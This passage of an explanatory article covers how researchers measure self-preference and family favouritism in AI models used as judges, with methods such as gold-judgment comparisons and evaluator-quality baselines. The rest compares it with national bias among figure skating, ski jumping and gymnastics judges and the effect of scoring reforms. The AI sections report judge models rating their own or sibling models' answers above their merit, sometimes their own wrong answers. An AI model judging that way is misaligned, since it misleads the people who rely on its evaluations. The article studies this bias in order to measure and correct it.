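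The judges were also inconsistent. When the two answers swapped places, the winner changed in 55.4% of cases, and in 78.8% for Gemma's judge. Random variation alone can't explain rates this high, because a judge that picks its preferred answer with probability *p* each time contradicts itself with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than one half. A judge that mostly picks whichever answer comes first will contradict itself more often than that. Awuni and colleagues scored these contradictions as ties, which removes the position bias but also any family preference in those pairs. Among the pairs with a consistent winner, the lift was 21.1 points, but they don't treat this as a better estimate because selecting those pairs gives more weight to the more consistent judges.

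The lift was positive in all 72 variants of the analysis, but it ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points, so its direction is better established than its size. Removing Qwen's judge reduced the lift to 3.7 points.

A panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates produced a different result from a balanced panel of one judge from each family in 18.5% of comparisons. Some of these differences would occur after any change of judges, since just removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of results. Still, neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0 are typically only about 1.1 points apart, so even a modest increase in score could change the rankings.

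### Adding a trusted verdict

Another approach is to compare the judge with a gold judgment, a trusted reference verdict. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, model the probability that judge A prefers its own answer to B's as σ(δ + *b*). Here δ is the true difference in quality, *b* is the judge's bias towards itself, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. An unbiased judge would prefer A's answer with probability σ(δ). Their measure, the DBG score, is the average difference between the two:

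$$\mathrm{DBG}=\mathbb{E}\,[\,\sigma(\delta+b)-\sigma(\delta)\,]$$

In practice, this is the share of comparisons a model wins when it judges itself, minus its share under the gold judgment. When Qwen2.5-72B judged its own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B, it gave itself 52.3% of the wins. Llama, judging the same answers, gave Qwen 50.0%, and the gold judgment gave Qwen 54.5%. Qwen therefore underrated itself by 2.2 points, and Llama overrated itself by 4.5. Without the gold judgment, Qwen would appear to favour itself by 2.3 points, because comparing two judges' verdicts on the same answers can't show which judge is responsible for the gap when both are contestants.

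The gold judgment in this study was a majority vote of three other models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. On 100 test questions, it agreed with human annotators 74% of the time. That is decent evidence about averages, but any preference the three models share becomes part of the standard.

For mathematics and code, researchers can check which answers are correct. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) did this and found that stronger models preferred their own answers more often, largely because those answers were objectively better. The harmful cases, in which a model preferred its own wrong answer, occurred mostly on questions the model was bad at answering.

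Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores, and allowed for the possibility that a judge and a human use the scale differently. Leaving out terms for a constant and for the quality being graded (such as helpfulness), their regression is:

$$\tilde S=\delta_j+\beta_j S+\gamma_j\,[\text{own answer}]+\lambda\,[\text{same family}]+\varepsilon$$

The human score is *S* and the judge's score is *S̃*. The judge's general leniency is δ, and β measures how closely its scores follow the human ones. Each bracket is 1 if the description applies and 0 otherwise, so γ is the bonus for the judge's own answers and λ is the bonus for its relatives' answers. In their illustration, β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and δ is 0. If the judge's own answer and another model's answer both have a human score of 0.5, the judge gives the other model's answer 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and its own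 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65.

The study applied this method to 5,364 answers from nine models, each scored by three trained people. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, and the GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The bonuses were small, but so were the differences between the models' scores. A gap of 0.02 between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be about as large as the bias.

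This method needs human scores that capture quality well, and the annotators often disagreed. If a model's answers are better in ways that the human scores miss, the regression counts the higher scores the judge gives for those strengths as bias. The method also assumes that humans and judge models share their other biases. Otherwise length bias, for example, could be mistaken for self-preference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues tested this by adding length to the regression, and their estimates barely changed.

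Researchers can also avoid the quality adjustment by comparing only answers of equal quality, as Yang and colleagues did with pairs like the two showerhead answers. Of their 20 judge models, 8 favoured their own answers, 9 favoured the other model's and 3 showed almost no bias.

### When the judge is guessing

Comparing a judge's verdicts with correct ones can make error look like bias. A judge model that decides by coin flip gives its own answers 50% of the wins, whatever their quality. If those answers deserve to win only 10% of the time, its DBG score is 40 points, which suggests favouritism. If they deserve to win 90% of the time, the score is −40, which suggests bias against its own answers.

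Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that something like this has inflated many published results. Models are often poor judges of questions they can't answer, and those are exactly the questions on which a vote for their own answer counts as harmful self-preference. Their solution, the evaluator-quality baseline, works as follows:

1. Take the questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's, and measure how likely the judge is to vote for it anyway.
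2. Replace the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the rival's.
3. Measure how likely the judge is to vote for this substitute.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first.

If *s* is the probability of voting for an answer over the rival's answer *R*, *J* is the judge's own answer and *K* is the substitute, the measure is:

$$T=\mathbb{E}\,[\,s(J,R)-s(K,R)\,]$$

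A judge that flips a coin votes for both with probability 0.5, and *T* is zero.

The researchers applied this to four earlier studies, covering 37,448 comparisons. Only 51% of the earlier examples of self-preference remained statistically significant. On average, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, leaving 10.4% as a possible preference for the judge's own work. (The paper's abstract seems to attach the 89.6% to the results that survived, but its main text and the lay summary on the conference's page for the paper both treat it as the part that poor judging explains.)

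The choice of baseline can reverse a study's conclusions about which models are biased. Chen and colleagues reported a DBG score of 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, and only 2.1 for the much larger Qwen2.5-14B, and concluded that larger models favour themselves less. Roytburg and colleagues reanalysed the data. They found that the small model had a 49.8% probability of voting for its own inferior answers and a 50.0% probability of voting for other models' inferior answers, so its choices were close to chance. The larger model's figures were 24.9% and 15.7%, so it made far fewer mistakes but was clearly more likely to make one in its own favour than in another model's.

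The judges outside the 51% may still be biased. Good models give few wrong answers, so some of these tests had very few examples. On one set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B's excess of 9.4 points narrowly missed significance with 29 examples. The substitute answers may also be wrong in more obvious ways than the judge's own, which would make the judge look biased. However, the results held up when the researchers used only substitutes with the same wrong answer as the judge's.

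The column comparison has the same problem, because it controls for the candidate's quality but not the judge's skill. A judge choosing at random would give every family 0.5. If Yi's judge had chosen at random, Yi's column gap would have been 0.5 − 0.421 = 0.079, almost exactly the 0.076 that Awuni and colleagues measured. Random choice can't explain Qwen's lift, because a random judge would have given Qwen less support than the other judges did. The evidence of family preference is therefore stronger for Qwen than for Yi, even though their column gaps are identical.

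### Which judge is right?

When a judge from the skater's country gives 85 and the other judges give 80, the gap is 5 points whether that judge marked too high or the others too low. A judge may know a national style of skating better than foreigners do, and a judge model may share standards that its developer deliberately trained into the whole model family. Liu and Shen list shared taste and better information as alternative explanations to favouritism, and tested them using skating competitions that draw the starting order at random. A judge's taste doesn't depend on the draw, yet judges gave skaters from their own country a smaller bonus the later those skaters performed. Liu and Shen calculate that at least a fifth of the average bonus must come from something other than taste or familiarity.

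Comparisons between judges also miss any bias that all the judges share, since it creates no difference between their scores. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) warns that using several judge models and reporting how well they agree does not remove such biases. In that study, judge models' ratings of a text's wordiness had a correlation of 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings, so the models shared a standard that differed from people's. A gold judgment made by other models would also miss shared biases. Human verdicts can expose them but introduce human biases. Checkable answers avoid both problems but exist only for tasks such as mathematics and code.

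## Competition records: how sports judges treat their compatriots

Researchers applying these methods to real competitions have found that judges favour compatriots in most of the sports studied carefully. Braeunig (2025), in *National bias in international sports judging*, reviewed 68 works. Of the 34 that tested whether judges give compatriots extra marks, half did not account for judges who are generous to everyone. Twelve of the others used regressions that controlled for this and other explanations, and all twelve found favouritism. They cover figure skating, ski jumping, diving, dressage and gymnastics, but found no favouritism in two branches of gymnastics.

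### How many points a compatriot gains

The best-known figure comes from Zitzewitz's 2006 study of figure skating, which used 25,068 marks that judges gave to 2,976 performances at 16 events in the 2000–01 and 2001–02 seasons, when the public could still see who gave which mark. Judges scored compatriots 0.45 within-performance standard deviations higher than the other judges did. This standard deviation measures how much a panel's marks for one performance usually vary. Judges gave each skater a technical mark and an artistic mark, each out of 6, and their totals for one performance had a standard deviation of 0.35 points, so the bonus was small, at about 0.16 points out of 12.

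A bias of 0.45 standard deviations is easy to detect. The average of 20 marks from one judge has a standard error of 1/√20, or 0.22 standard deviations. The bias is twice that, which is roughly the usual threshold for ruling out chance. Zitzewitz puts the necessary sample at 20 to 25 performances.

Some of the bonus may come from judges who are unsure which of two marks to give. In a 1996 study of Olympic skating that Braeunig describes, Campbell and Galbraith suggested that such judges give a compatriot the higher mark and pick at random for everyone else. The old scale moved in tenths, so this would add an average of 0.05 points per mark, or 0.1 points over two marks. A judge who was unsure about every mark could therefore produce more than half of the 0.16-point bonus without giving a mark that seemed wrong.

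*Nationalistic bias among international experts* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2022) compares the marks that different judges gave the same ski jump at World Cups, World Championships and Olympics from 2010–11 to 2016–17. According to Science Norway's *Ski jumping judges favour contestants from their own nations*, the study covered 76,775 marks from 203 competitions. Russian judges gave compatriots 0.22 style points more on average than their colleagues did. Because judges mark in half points, this amounts to an extra half point on almost every second jump. The standard deviation of a panel's marks for one jump was only 0.3. French, Czech and Polish judges also favoured their compatriots, while Norwegian and Finnish judges did not.

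The bias was larger among judges from countries that score badly on Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index. Zitzewitz found the same in skating. But according to Braeunig, a later study of gymnastics found no such link. Sandberg (2018) found no relationship in dressage between judges' bias and measures of nationalism in their countries.

Emerson, Seltzer and Lin (2009) studied diving at the 2000 Olympics with a regression that allowed for each judge's leniency, and found significant favouritism. Emerson and Meredith reached the same conclusion about the same event with a permutation test, which measures how often randomly shuffling the labels produces a gap as large. The dressage judges in Sandberg's study favoured both riders and horses from their own country, but gave no additional bonus for the combination. Krumer and colleagues found that the raw average bonus in freeski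 halfpipe, before trimming, was 0.43 points for men and 0.58 for women on a 100-point scale.

Braeunig estimates that judges in skating, ski jumping and dressage give compatriots a bonus of 13% to 50% of the standard deviation among judges' scores for the same performance. One judge's bonus of this size is hard to notice on a single score sheet because honest judges' scores differ by more than that.

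### Gymnastics, branch by branch

*National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013–2016 Olympic Cycle* (Heiniger and Mercier, 2018) used marks from 21 competitions, including the 2016 Olympics. It took the panel's median mark as a routine's true quality and measured how far each judge's mark was from that median, after subtracting the judge's usual leniency.

They also accounted for how hard each routine was to mark. In men's artistic gymnastics, an average judge's error has a standard deviation of 0.31 points on a routine worth 7.0 but only 0.09 on one worth 9.5. An extra 0.2 points could be an ordinary mistake on the weaker routine, but it is more than twice the typical error on the better one. The same researchers compared eight sports in *Judging the Judges* (2018) and found that judges generally agreed most about the best and worst performances and least about mediocre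 ones. The exception was dressage, where judges disagreed more as the riding got better, so a medal depends more on who is judging.

The table gives each bonus as a multiple of the typical error for a routine of that quality. An asterisk marks estimates that are not statistically significant.

| Branch | Marks | Marks for compatriots | Bonus, all gymnasts | Bonus, top eight finalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
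| Men's artistic | 46,748 | 909 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Women's artistic | 23,515 | 522 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Rhythmic | 17,673 | 405 | 0.34 | 0.30* |
| Aerobic | 6,396 | 200 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Acrobatic | 4,874 | 257 | 0.04* | 0.08* |
| Trampoline | 7,278 | 343 | −0.05* | 0.02* |

The standard errors for all gymnasts are 0.06 in acrobatics and 0.05 in trampoline, small enough to rule out a bonus close to the one in men's artistic gymnastics. Small samples therefore don't explain the results in these two disciplines.

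For the best men, a bonus of 0.68 equals 0.06 to 0.15 points, or about a tenth of the judges' total deductions from such a routine. Heiniger and Mercier conclude from the larger bonuses in finals that judges "bend the rules further when it counts". Braeunig objects that they didn't test whether the increase could be due to chance, and lists studies of skating, ski jumping and dressage in which bias did not grow with the stakes.

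Individual judges varied far more than the averages suggest, so a judge's nationality is a poor guide to that judge's bias. Some judges gave compatriots a bonus two or three times the typical error. In men's artistic gymnastics, the average bias was 0.71 for South Korea's judges and −0.12 for the Netherlands', but part of that difference came from one Korean judge with a very large bias and two Dutch judges who were unusually hard on their compatriots.

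The researchers recalculated the artistic gymnastics finals without the compatriots' marks to see how the bonuses affected the results. Organisers can usually find neutral judges for single-apparatus finals, and only 4 of 740 performances there had a compatriot on the panel. All-around finals need too many judges for that, and 330 of 1,990 performances had one. Removing the compatriots' marks changed the order in 42% of the all-around finals but changed the podium only once, in 2013.

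The 42% overstates the effect of bias, because dropping any judge's marks would move some gymnasts up or down. However, the calculation leaves the other judges' marks unchanged, so it would miss any help they gave. Heiniger and Mercier advise against larger panels for these finals because the extra judges might be less accurate, more judges would be marking compatriots, and vote trading might become more tempting.

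### How the rest of the panel responds

Zitzewitz found that when a skater had a compatriot on the panel, the other judges also gave higher marks. He estimated that together they contributed 70 to 75% of the skater's advantage on the panels in his data. The compatriot's mark rose about three times as much as each of the others', but there were more of them. On a panel of nine, if the compatriot adds 3 units and the other eight add 1 each, the other judges contribute 8 of the 11 units, or 73%.

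Vote trading would produce this pattern, but so would judges' reluctance to stand out from a colleague. To look for trading, Zitzewitz tried every way of dividing the ten countries with the most competitors into two blocs, with the option of leaving some out. The best fit put Canada, Germany, Italy and the United States in one bloc and France, Poland, Russia and Ukraine in the other, with China and Japan in neither. Although his data excluded the disputed pairs contest at the 2002 Olympics, these blocs matched the ones alleged to have voted together in that contest, except that the allegations put China with Russia.

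The existence of blocs doesn't prove that judges made deals, though. Braeunig notes that the study found little favouritism within each bloc, and that Emerson and colleagues criticised its statistical testing. In Zitzewitz's later data, from 2003 to 2009, the only significant effect between the blocs was that western judges lowered eastern skaters' scores. That looks more like hostility or a difference in taste than an exchange of favours.

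A better sign of vote trading in the later data is that skaters scored higher when a compatriot judged another discipline at the same event, such as ice dance when the skater competed in pairs. This compatriot never marked the skater, but raised the judged part of the score by 0.094 points, compared with 0.390 points for a compatriot on the skater's own panel. A promise by the compatriot to return the favour in the other contest would explain this.

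In Zitzewitz's later study, having a compatriot judge raised the panel's average score by 14 to 18% of a within-performance standard deviation. He had earlier found an effect of 45% for a single judge, which would raise the average of a nine-judge panel by only 5%. The panel effect is about three times that, which supports his view that the other judges mattered, whatever their reasons. Braeunig doubts that vote trading adds much, because 14 to 18% is so much smaller than 45%, but this compares a panel's average with a single judge's score.

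In Zitzewitz's 2006 study, when a ski jumper had a compatriot on the judging panel, the other four judges seemed to lower their marks by just enough to cancel the extra points from the compatriot. They did this most when the compatriot came from a country with a history of strong bias.

Later work has not confirmed this. Krumer and colleagues found no significant reaction by other judges in their much larger sample, and argued that the earlier result might be partly due to how researchers control for home advantage. In another 2022 study, Bouwens and colleagues found that ski jumping judges added to a colleague's bias, but only at events without spectators. If ski jumping judges react to each other, the effect is probably small. In dressage, Sandberg found that judges raised their marks for riders who had a compatriot elsewhere on the panel, as in skating.

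### Loyalty or shared taste

Shared taste could explain some of the bonus that skating judges give compatriots, and the judges may not know they are giving it, as BuzzFeed News' *The Edge* points out.

Some evidence suggests that taste affects how judges treat their compatriots. *The Impact of Age on Nationality Bias and Cultural Proximity Bias* (2020) found that ski jumping judges also favour jumpers from countries with a culture similar to their own, and that younger judges favour their compatriots less. *Patriotic bias in sports judging* (Braeunig, 2025) found a clear bias among skating judges and a negligible one among snowboarding judges, and linked it to the training and contacts that judges and athletes share within a national system.

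Familiarity can have a similar effect. In experiments by Ste-Marie, gymnastics judges gave higher marks to gymnasts they had seen before, and in related experiments memory effects persisted when the athletes wore different clothes. Ste-Marie thought the effect would be limited in real competitions, because judges who remember an athlete can try to correct for it. Awuni and colleagues similarly found that judge models favour text that is predictable to them.

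Taste can't easily explain why judges' marks for foreign skaters in Zitzewitz's data depended on who else was on the panel. A Canadian judge's opinion of Russian skating shouldn't change because a Russian colleague has joined. The bias also extended beyond matters of taste. It was nearly as large for grades of execution, which cover technical points such as whether a skater used the correct edge of the blade, as for choreography and interpretation. The gymnastics study also found clear bias, even though its marks are mostly deductions for faults listed in a rulebook.

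These arguments are weaker when applied to the bonus that judges give their compatriots. A national school of skating could teach its own view of good technique, and Liu and Shen's test with random starting orders ruled out taste as an explanation for only part of the bonus. Zitzewitz concedes that a compatriot judge might be correcting an unfair bias among the foreign judges.

A judge who wants a compatriot to win could also mark down the gymnasts ranked just above and below. Heiniger and Mercier found no significant sign of this in any branch of gymnastics, and their 2021 update found only slight penalties, in women's artistic and rhythmic gymnastics. This suggests that most judges favor compatriots more because they like their routines or want to be kind to them than because they want to change the ranking. But a judge who did want to change the ranking might also avoid marking rivals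 down, because doing so to several gymnasts would create more outliers for officials to notice.

### Who chooses the judges

Judges also have to please whoever appoints them. Zitzewitz compared judges' past bias with their later appointments and found that national skating federations tended to send the most biased judges, while in ski jumping the international federation picked the least biased.

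Judges seemed to know this. Ski jumping judges were less biased at minor events than at major ones, and Zitzewitz interprets this as an effort to keep their records clean in the hope of judging the Olympics. But skating judges were more biased at minor events, and he suggests pressure from their federations may have made them more biased than they wanted to be. Katarina Witt, a former Olympic skating champion from East Germany, said of judges in state-controlled systems, "They were told to. They had no choice."

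Science News' *Figure skating judges get a 10 for duplicity* reports that having a compatriot on the panel moved a skater up about two places at the 2002 Olympics. Ski jumpers in the 2006 study also got higher marks from compatriots, but they gained no net advantage because the other judges offset the bonus. The appointment system may not fully explain this difference, since the two sports also differ in their scoring.

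Gymnastics provides another test of central selection. The International Gymnastics Federation (FIG) drew most of its judges at random from candidates nominated by national federations, but it picked two "reference judges" for each panel itself. The reference judges' average counted for half of the final score if it differed enough from the panel's score and the two judges agreed closely with each other. *Judging the Judges* (Mercier and Heiniger, 2018), a gymnastics paper with the same main title as the eight-sport comparison, found that reference judges were no more accurate than the rest, and were less accurate in some branches. In one apparatus final, a biased reference judge raised a compatriot's score by 0.267 points, though the gymnast still finished last. Mercier and Heiniger advised the FIG to keep the additional judges but take away their extra power.

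### Scoring the judges

The FIG can check who is accurate because it gives its judges marks of their own. Its Judge Evaluation Program, which dates from 2006 and which Mercier and Heiniger rebuilt, begins with a control score, an estimate of what the routine deserved. During a competition this is the median of the available marks. Afterwards, a technical committee of two to seven people may review the video and set a better one. The judge's marking score for a routine is the error divided by the typical error for a routine of that quality on that apparatus:

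$$m=\frac{s-c}{\sigma_d(c)}$$

Here *s* is the judge's mark, *c* is the control score, and σ is the standard deviation of judges' errors, which the researchers estimated by fitting a curve to past marks. In men's artistic gymnastics, a mark that is 0.2 points too high is 0.2/0.31 = 0.65 standard deviations above the control score for a routine worth 7.0, and 0.2/0.09 = 2.2 for a routine worth 9.5. Each apparatus has its own curve because some, such as the pommel horse, are harder to judge than others, such as the vault. With a single curve for all of them, pommel horse judges would look less competent than they are.

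A judge's overall marking score combines the scores for *n* routines:

$$M=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum m^2}$$

A perfect judge would get 0, and a judge with typical errors gets 1. Squaring the errors makes large ones count heavily but also removes their direction. A judge whose scores are always too high by one typical error gets 1, and so does a judge whose scores are too high by that amount half the time and too low by that amount the other half.

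The overall marking score therefore detects favouritism poorly. In men's artistic gymnastics, only about 2% of marks go to compatriots. Suppose a judge of ordinary accuracy raises every compatriot's mark by twice the typical error, which is as much as some of the worst offenders do. The average of *m*² rises from 1 to 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 5 = 1.08, and the marking score from 1 to only 1.04. The FIG has to examine the judge's marks for compatriots separately to find this bias.

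The program does look for suspicious individual marks. At first, the researchers flagged any mark more than two typical errors from the control score, but this mostly caught erratic judges. As they point out, an erratic judge can be unbiased and a precise one can be dishonest. They now compare each judge with that judge's own record, and flag a mark if its error exceeds

$$\max(2\,\sigma_d(c)\,M,\;0.1)$$

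Suppose a judge gives a compatriot an extra 0.2 on a routine worth 9.0, where the typical error is 0.15. If the judge is very accurate, with a marking score of 0.5, the limit is 0.15 and the program flags the mark. The same mark passes if it comes from an erratic judge with a score of 1.5, whose limit is 0.45. Erratic judges can therefore hide favouritism, but their errors also make an Olympic appointment less likely, because the FIG uses marking scores to choose judges for the most important competitions.

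The rule flags about 5% of marks. A flag isn't proof of cheating, because the judge may have missed a fault or been the only one to see it. Large disagreements lead to a video review and, very rarely, to disciplinary action. Heiniger and Mercier think the FIG should go further, probably by banning the judges whose records show the largest biases.

An earlier version of the program also scored judges on whether they put gymnasts in the right order. Mercier and Heiniger tested this by simulating 1,000 average judges marking the men's floor final at the 2016 Olympics. Depending on the formula, the ranking score either repeated what the marking score already showed or penalized good judges for one small error between two close competitors. The FIG dropped the ranking score for this reason, and because it did not want to reward judges who rank everyone correctly but break the rules by marking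 everyone too high.

The system depends on the control score. If most of a panel shares a bias, the median shifts with it, and the program may flag the one judge who scored the routine correctly. Video review can correct this only if the reviewers are independent. Mercier and Heiniger warn that some reviewers may be friends of the judges they are checking and may know those judges' marks.

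## What happened when sports changed their judging rules

Sports bodies have changed their judging rules several times to try to reduce favouritism. These changes are the nearest thing to experiments on real judges, but the organisers usually changed more than one thing at once, which makes the effect of each change hard to isolate.

### Two scandals and the reforms that followed

At the 1998 Winter Olympics, a fellow judge taped the Ukrainian judge Yuri Balkov saying in advance how he planned to rank the skaters. Four years later, a Russian pair won gold, allegedly through a deal in their favour, although most observers thought a Canadian pair had skated better. The French judge was suspended for misconduct, and the Canadians also received gold medals while the Russians kept theirs, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026).

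Zitzewitz describes how the ISU then changed the rules in two steps. Starting in the 2002–03 season, it stopped revealing which judge gave which mark and randomly left some judges out of the score. In 2003–04 it introduced the code of points, the system of base values, grades and trimmed means that skating still uses, at first only for Grand Prix events. Some competitions in between hid which judge gave which mark but still used the old scale, so researchers can study the effect of anonymity separately from that of the new scoring.

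Under the code of points, a typical large panel had 12 judges. The ISU dropped three at random, then trimmed the marks of the other nine. It argued, correctly, that conspirators would need a larger group to be certain of controlling the result, but the random draw gave little protection. Two allied judges would both be dropped only (3 × 2)/(12 × 11) of the time, or 4.5%. On average, the remaining nine would include the same proportion of biased judges as the original 12.

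The draw also makes the score less precise. If the judges' errors are independent, a plain average of nine marks has a variance one third larger than an average of twelve. The statistician John Emerson found that the silver and bronze medallists in the pairs contest at the 2006 World Championships would have swapped places if every judge's marks had counted.

Besides hiding judges' names, the ISU listed them at major championships as representing the ISU instead of their countries. It removed the link between judges and marks from some score sheets it had already published, and in 2010 it began shuffling the columns so that outsiders couldn't follow one anonymous judge's marks down the page. The American federation opposed the secrecy and kept publishing each judge's marks at its own national competitions.

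### Favouritism under secret marks

Zitzewitz estimated how much a compatriot on the panel raised a skater's score in each of the three periods. The first two estimates use the old scale, which had a maximum of 12. The third uses code-of-points scores, which averaged about 59 per performance. The last column makes the periods comparable by dividing each estimate by the standard deviation of scores across skaters in the same round.

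| Period | Events | Performances | Average panel | Gain in points | Gain relative to differences between skaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named marks, old scale (2000–02) | 16 | 2,976 | 8.4 | 0.053 | 0.043 |
| Secret marks, old scale (2002–04) | 23 | 3,678 | 11.1 | 0.064 | 0.052 |
| Secret marks, code of points (2003–09) | 107 | 15,159 | 10.2 | 0.612 | 0.051 |

The gain was about 20% larger after the marks became secret, but the increase was far from statistically significant. The two estimates have standard errors of 0.043 and 0.035, so the difference of 0.011 between them has a standard error of roughly 0.055. These figures are compatible with secrecy having tripled the gain or eliminated it. For artistic impression marks, which show the clearest favouritism, the estimate was 0.033 in both periods.

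The data support only the weaker conclusion that there is no sign of the improvement the ISU promised. Zitzewitz adds that the larger panels should have reduced skaters' gain from having a compatriot on the panel, even if secrecy had no effect. He calculates that dilution would reduce this gain by only about 6%, because the other judges' generosity doesn't shrink as the panel grows. But a judge on a larger panel also has less influence on the result and more colleagues to be compared with, which both weaken the temptation to cheat.

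Skaters competing in their own country may have benefited as well. Their advantage was −0.006 points before the reform and 0.124 afterwards. Perhaps host-country judges became bolder about helping their own skaters, or foreign judges became more generous to the hosts, or the skaters did better at home in those two seasons. Secret marks make it impossible to tell the first two explanations apart.

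Zitzewitz blames the failure on the loss of outside checks, which opponents of secrecy had warned about. The ISU said it would monitor the judges itself. He argues that a single official monitor can have its own preferences or come under the influence of the people it monitors, whereas anyone can become an outside monitor, and outside monitors have reason to expose each other's mistakes. He also suspects that some of the measures were meant to reduce the appearance of corruption, since shuffling columns would hardly hinder insiders who were trading votes. He suggested publishing the marks as a ready-made dataset, which would make outside checks easier without helping conspirators, who already know what to look for.

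### What the code of points changed

The new scoring system moved much of the decision away from the judges. About half of the variation in total scores now came from base values and fixed deductions, which compatriot judges didn't affect. Zitzewitz found that skaters also didn't benefit from having a compatriot as technical controller, the official who leads the technical panel. He suggests that the panel's decisions may be more objective, or that working as a group may limit each official's discretion.

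Favouritism was no smaller in the part of the score that judges still decided. Relative to the differences between skaters, the gain in grades of execution was 0.060, compared with 0.028 for the old technical marks. For programme components it was 0.062, compared with 0.057 for artistic impression. The system therefore limited favouritism by giving judges less to decide, and apparently did not make them fairer. The largest gains were in ice dance, at 0.82 points per performance, compared with 0.34 in the women's event and none in the men's. Ice dance puts less emphasis on jumps, so more of the score depends on opinion.

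Trimming the highest and lowest marks was of limited use here because the whole panel's marks spread out a little when it included a compatriot. If favouritism had come from one patriotic judge marking far above the rest, a compatriot's presence would have widened the gap between the highest mark and the median much more than it widened the spread of the middle half of the panel. Under the code of points, both grew by about 3%.

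### The return of names

The International Skating Union voted to end secret marks before the 2016–17 season. In 1,632 senior performances at major competitions between October 2016 and December 2017, judges scored compatriots 3.4 points higher than other skaters, relative to the rest of the panel and after adjustment for each judge's usual generosity. The difference ranged from 2.2 points in the women's short programme to 4.8 in the free dance. For 27 of the 214 judges, randomly shuffling their scores would produce a preference as large as theirs less than once in 100,000 tries.

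So naming the judges did not stop them from favouring compatriots. It may have restrained them, but nobody outside the ISU has individual marks from the secret years to compare. The 3.4 points can't be compared with Zitzewitz's 0.612, since one figure describes a single judge's marks and the other a whole panel's average. Named marks clearly did let outsiders identify particular judges within a year and a half, which had been impossible for more than a decade.

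### Trimming in freeski halfpipe

Skating introduced trimming alongside many other changes, so the effect of trimming can't be separated from theirs. Freeski halfpipe is a cleaner test. Skiers perform tricks in a large channel of snow, and each judge gives the whole run a single mark out of 100. Until the 2018–19 season, the score was the plain average of five judges' marks. The sport then moved to six judges, or occasionally seven, and began dropping the highest and lowest marks. The official results show the dropped marks struck out, so anyone can see which judges gave them.

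Krumer and colleagues compared 13,695 marks from before the rule change with 15,688 from after it. Judges' average bonus for compatriots fell by two thirds, from 0.365 points to 0.125. These are the marks the judges gave, before any trimming, so the new rule can't have reduced the bonus mechanically, and if the fall is real, the judges changed how they marked.

The researchers also counted how often a compatriot's mark was the highest on the panel. A neutral judge would give the highest mark 20% of the time on a panel of five and 16.7% of the time on a panel of six.

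| | Men, before | Men, after | Women, before | Women, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compatriot judge gave the highest mark | 28.1% | 19.4% | 27.9% | 21.2% |
| Expected from a neutral judge | 20% | 16.7% | 20% | 16.7% |

The men's figure after the change is statistically indistinguishable from neutrality, but the women's is not.

Overall, the bonus fell by 0.240 points, which is not statistically significant. The standard error is 0.168, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.57 to a rise of 0.09. The bonus fell significantly in men's finals, from 0.635 to 0.105, but barely changed in women's finals, from 0.477 to 0.468. Krumer and colleagues emphasise that the bonus after the change isn't significant in any group, but in women's finals this is due more to the small sample than to a small bias.

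The panel also grew when trimming began, but Krumer and colleagues show that this can't account for most of the 66% fall in the bonus. The bonus is the compatriot's mark minus the average of the other marks. If nobody changes their marking, adding a sixth judge reduces the bonus by at most 20%. That happens when the new judge gives the same mark as a compatriot whose mark was the highest.

A change in personnel is harder to rule out as an explanation. The study includes 29 judges from before the change and 38 from after it, but only 12 worked in both periods. The regression accounts for how strict each judge was in each season, but it doesn't distinguish judges becoming less patriotic from patriotic judges leaving. In 2019–20, only a season after trimming began, the sport also introduced an automatic alert for large gaps between judges' marks. Snowboard halfpipe, which has always trimmed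 its marks, might have served as a comparison, but the study doesn't use it.

Krumer and colleagues cite a 2023 laboratory experiment by Louis and others that is consistent with the freeski results. Some people misreported their preferences at every level of trimming, but those who lied stayed closer to the truth as the trimming became heavier. Trimming probably restrains human judges somewhat, though the field evidence is one study with an uncertain estimate.

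### Judges who watch each other

If trimming does restrain judges, it is probably because they worry about their reputations. Lee, who had found that skating judges adjusted their marks to agree with the panel, returned to the subject in 2008 in *Outlier Aversion in Subjective Evaluation*. The problem with outlier aversion is that an honest judge with an unusual opinion has the same reason to hide it as a dishonest one.

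Letting judges see each other's marks strengthens their tendency to agree. In *Open feedback in gymnastic judging causes conformity bias based on informational influencing* (2008), Boen and colleagues found that gymnastics judges gave more similar marks when they learned their colleagues' marks. They concluded that the judges were using those marks as information about the right standard, and were not just trying to fit in.

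Conformity can hide favouritism while making it more effective. If a judge inflates a compatriot's score to 85 and four neutral colleagues see it, wonder whether they have missed something and each add a point, the athlete's final score rises by a point. But the biased judge's score is now closer to the others, so bias would appear to have fallen when the judges' scores for the same performance were compared.

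Freeski judges don't seem to have converged. If they had, their marks for the same run should have become less spread out, but the spread stayed about the same after trimming began and rose slightly in the men's event. The gap alert didn't reduce the spread either.

### The 2026 Olympic ice dance

The ice dance at the 2026 Olympics is an example of judging under the current skating rules. Each couple performs a rhythm dance and a free dance, and the two scores are added. NBC Olympics reports final totals of 225.82 for Fournier Beaudry and Cizeron of France and 224.39 for Chock and Bates of the United States, a margin of 1.43 points.

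More than half of that margin came from the technical panel rather than the judges' marks. The ISU's *Judges Details per Skater* (2026) for the rhythm dance shows that the panel gave the French a higher difficulty level for one step sequence, worth 0.75 points in base value. In the free dance, both couples had a base value of 46.79, so only the judges' marks separated them.

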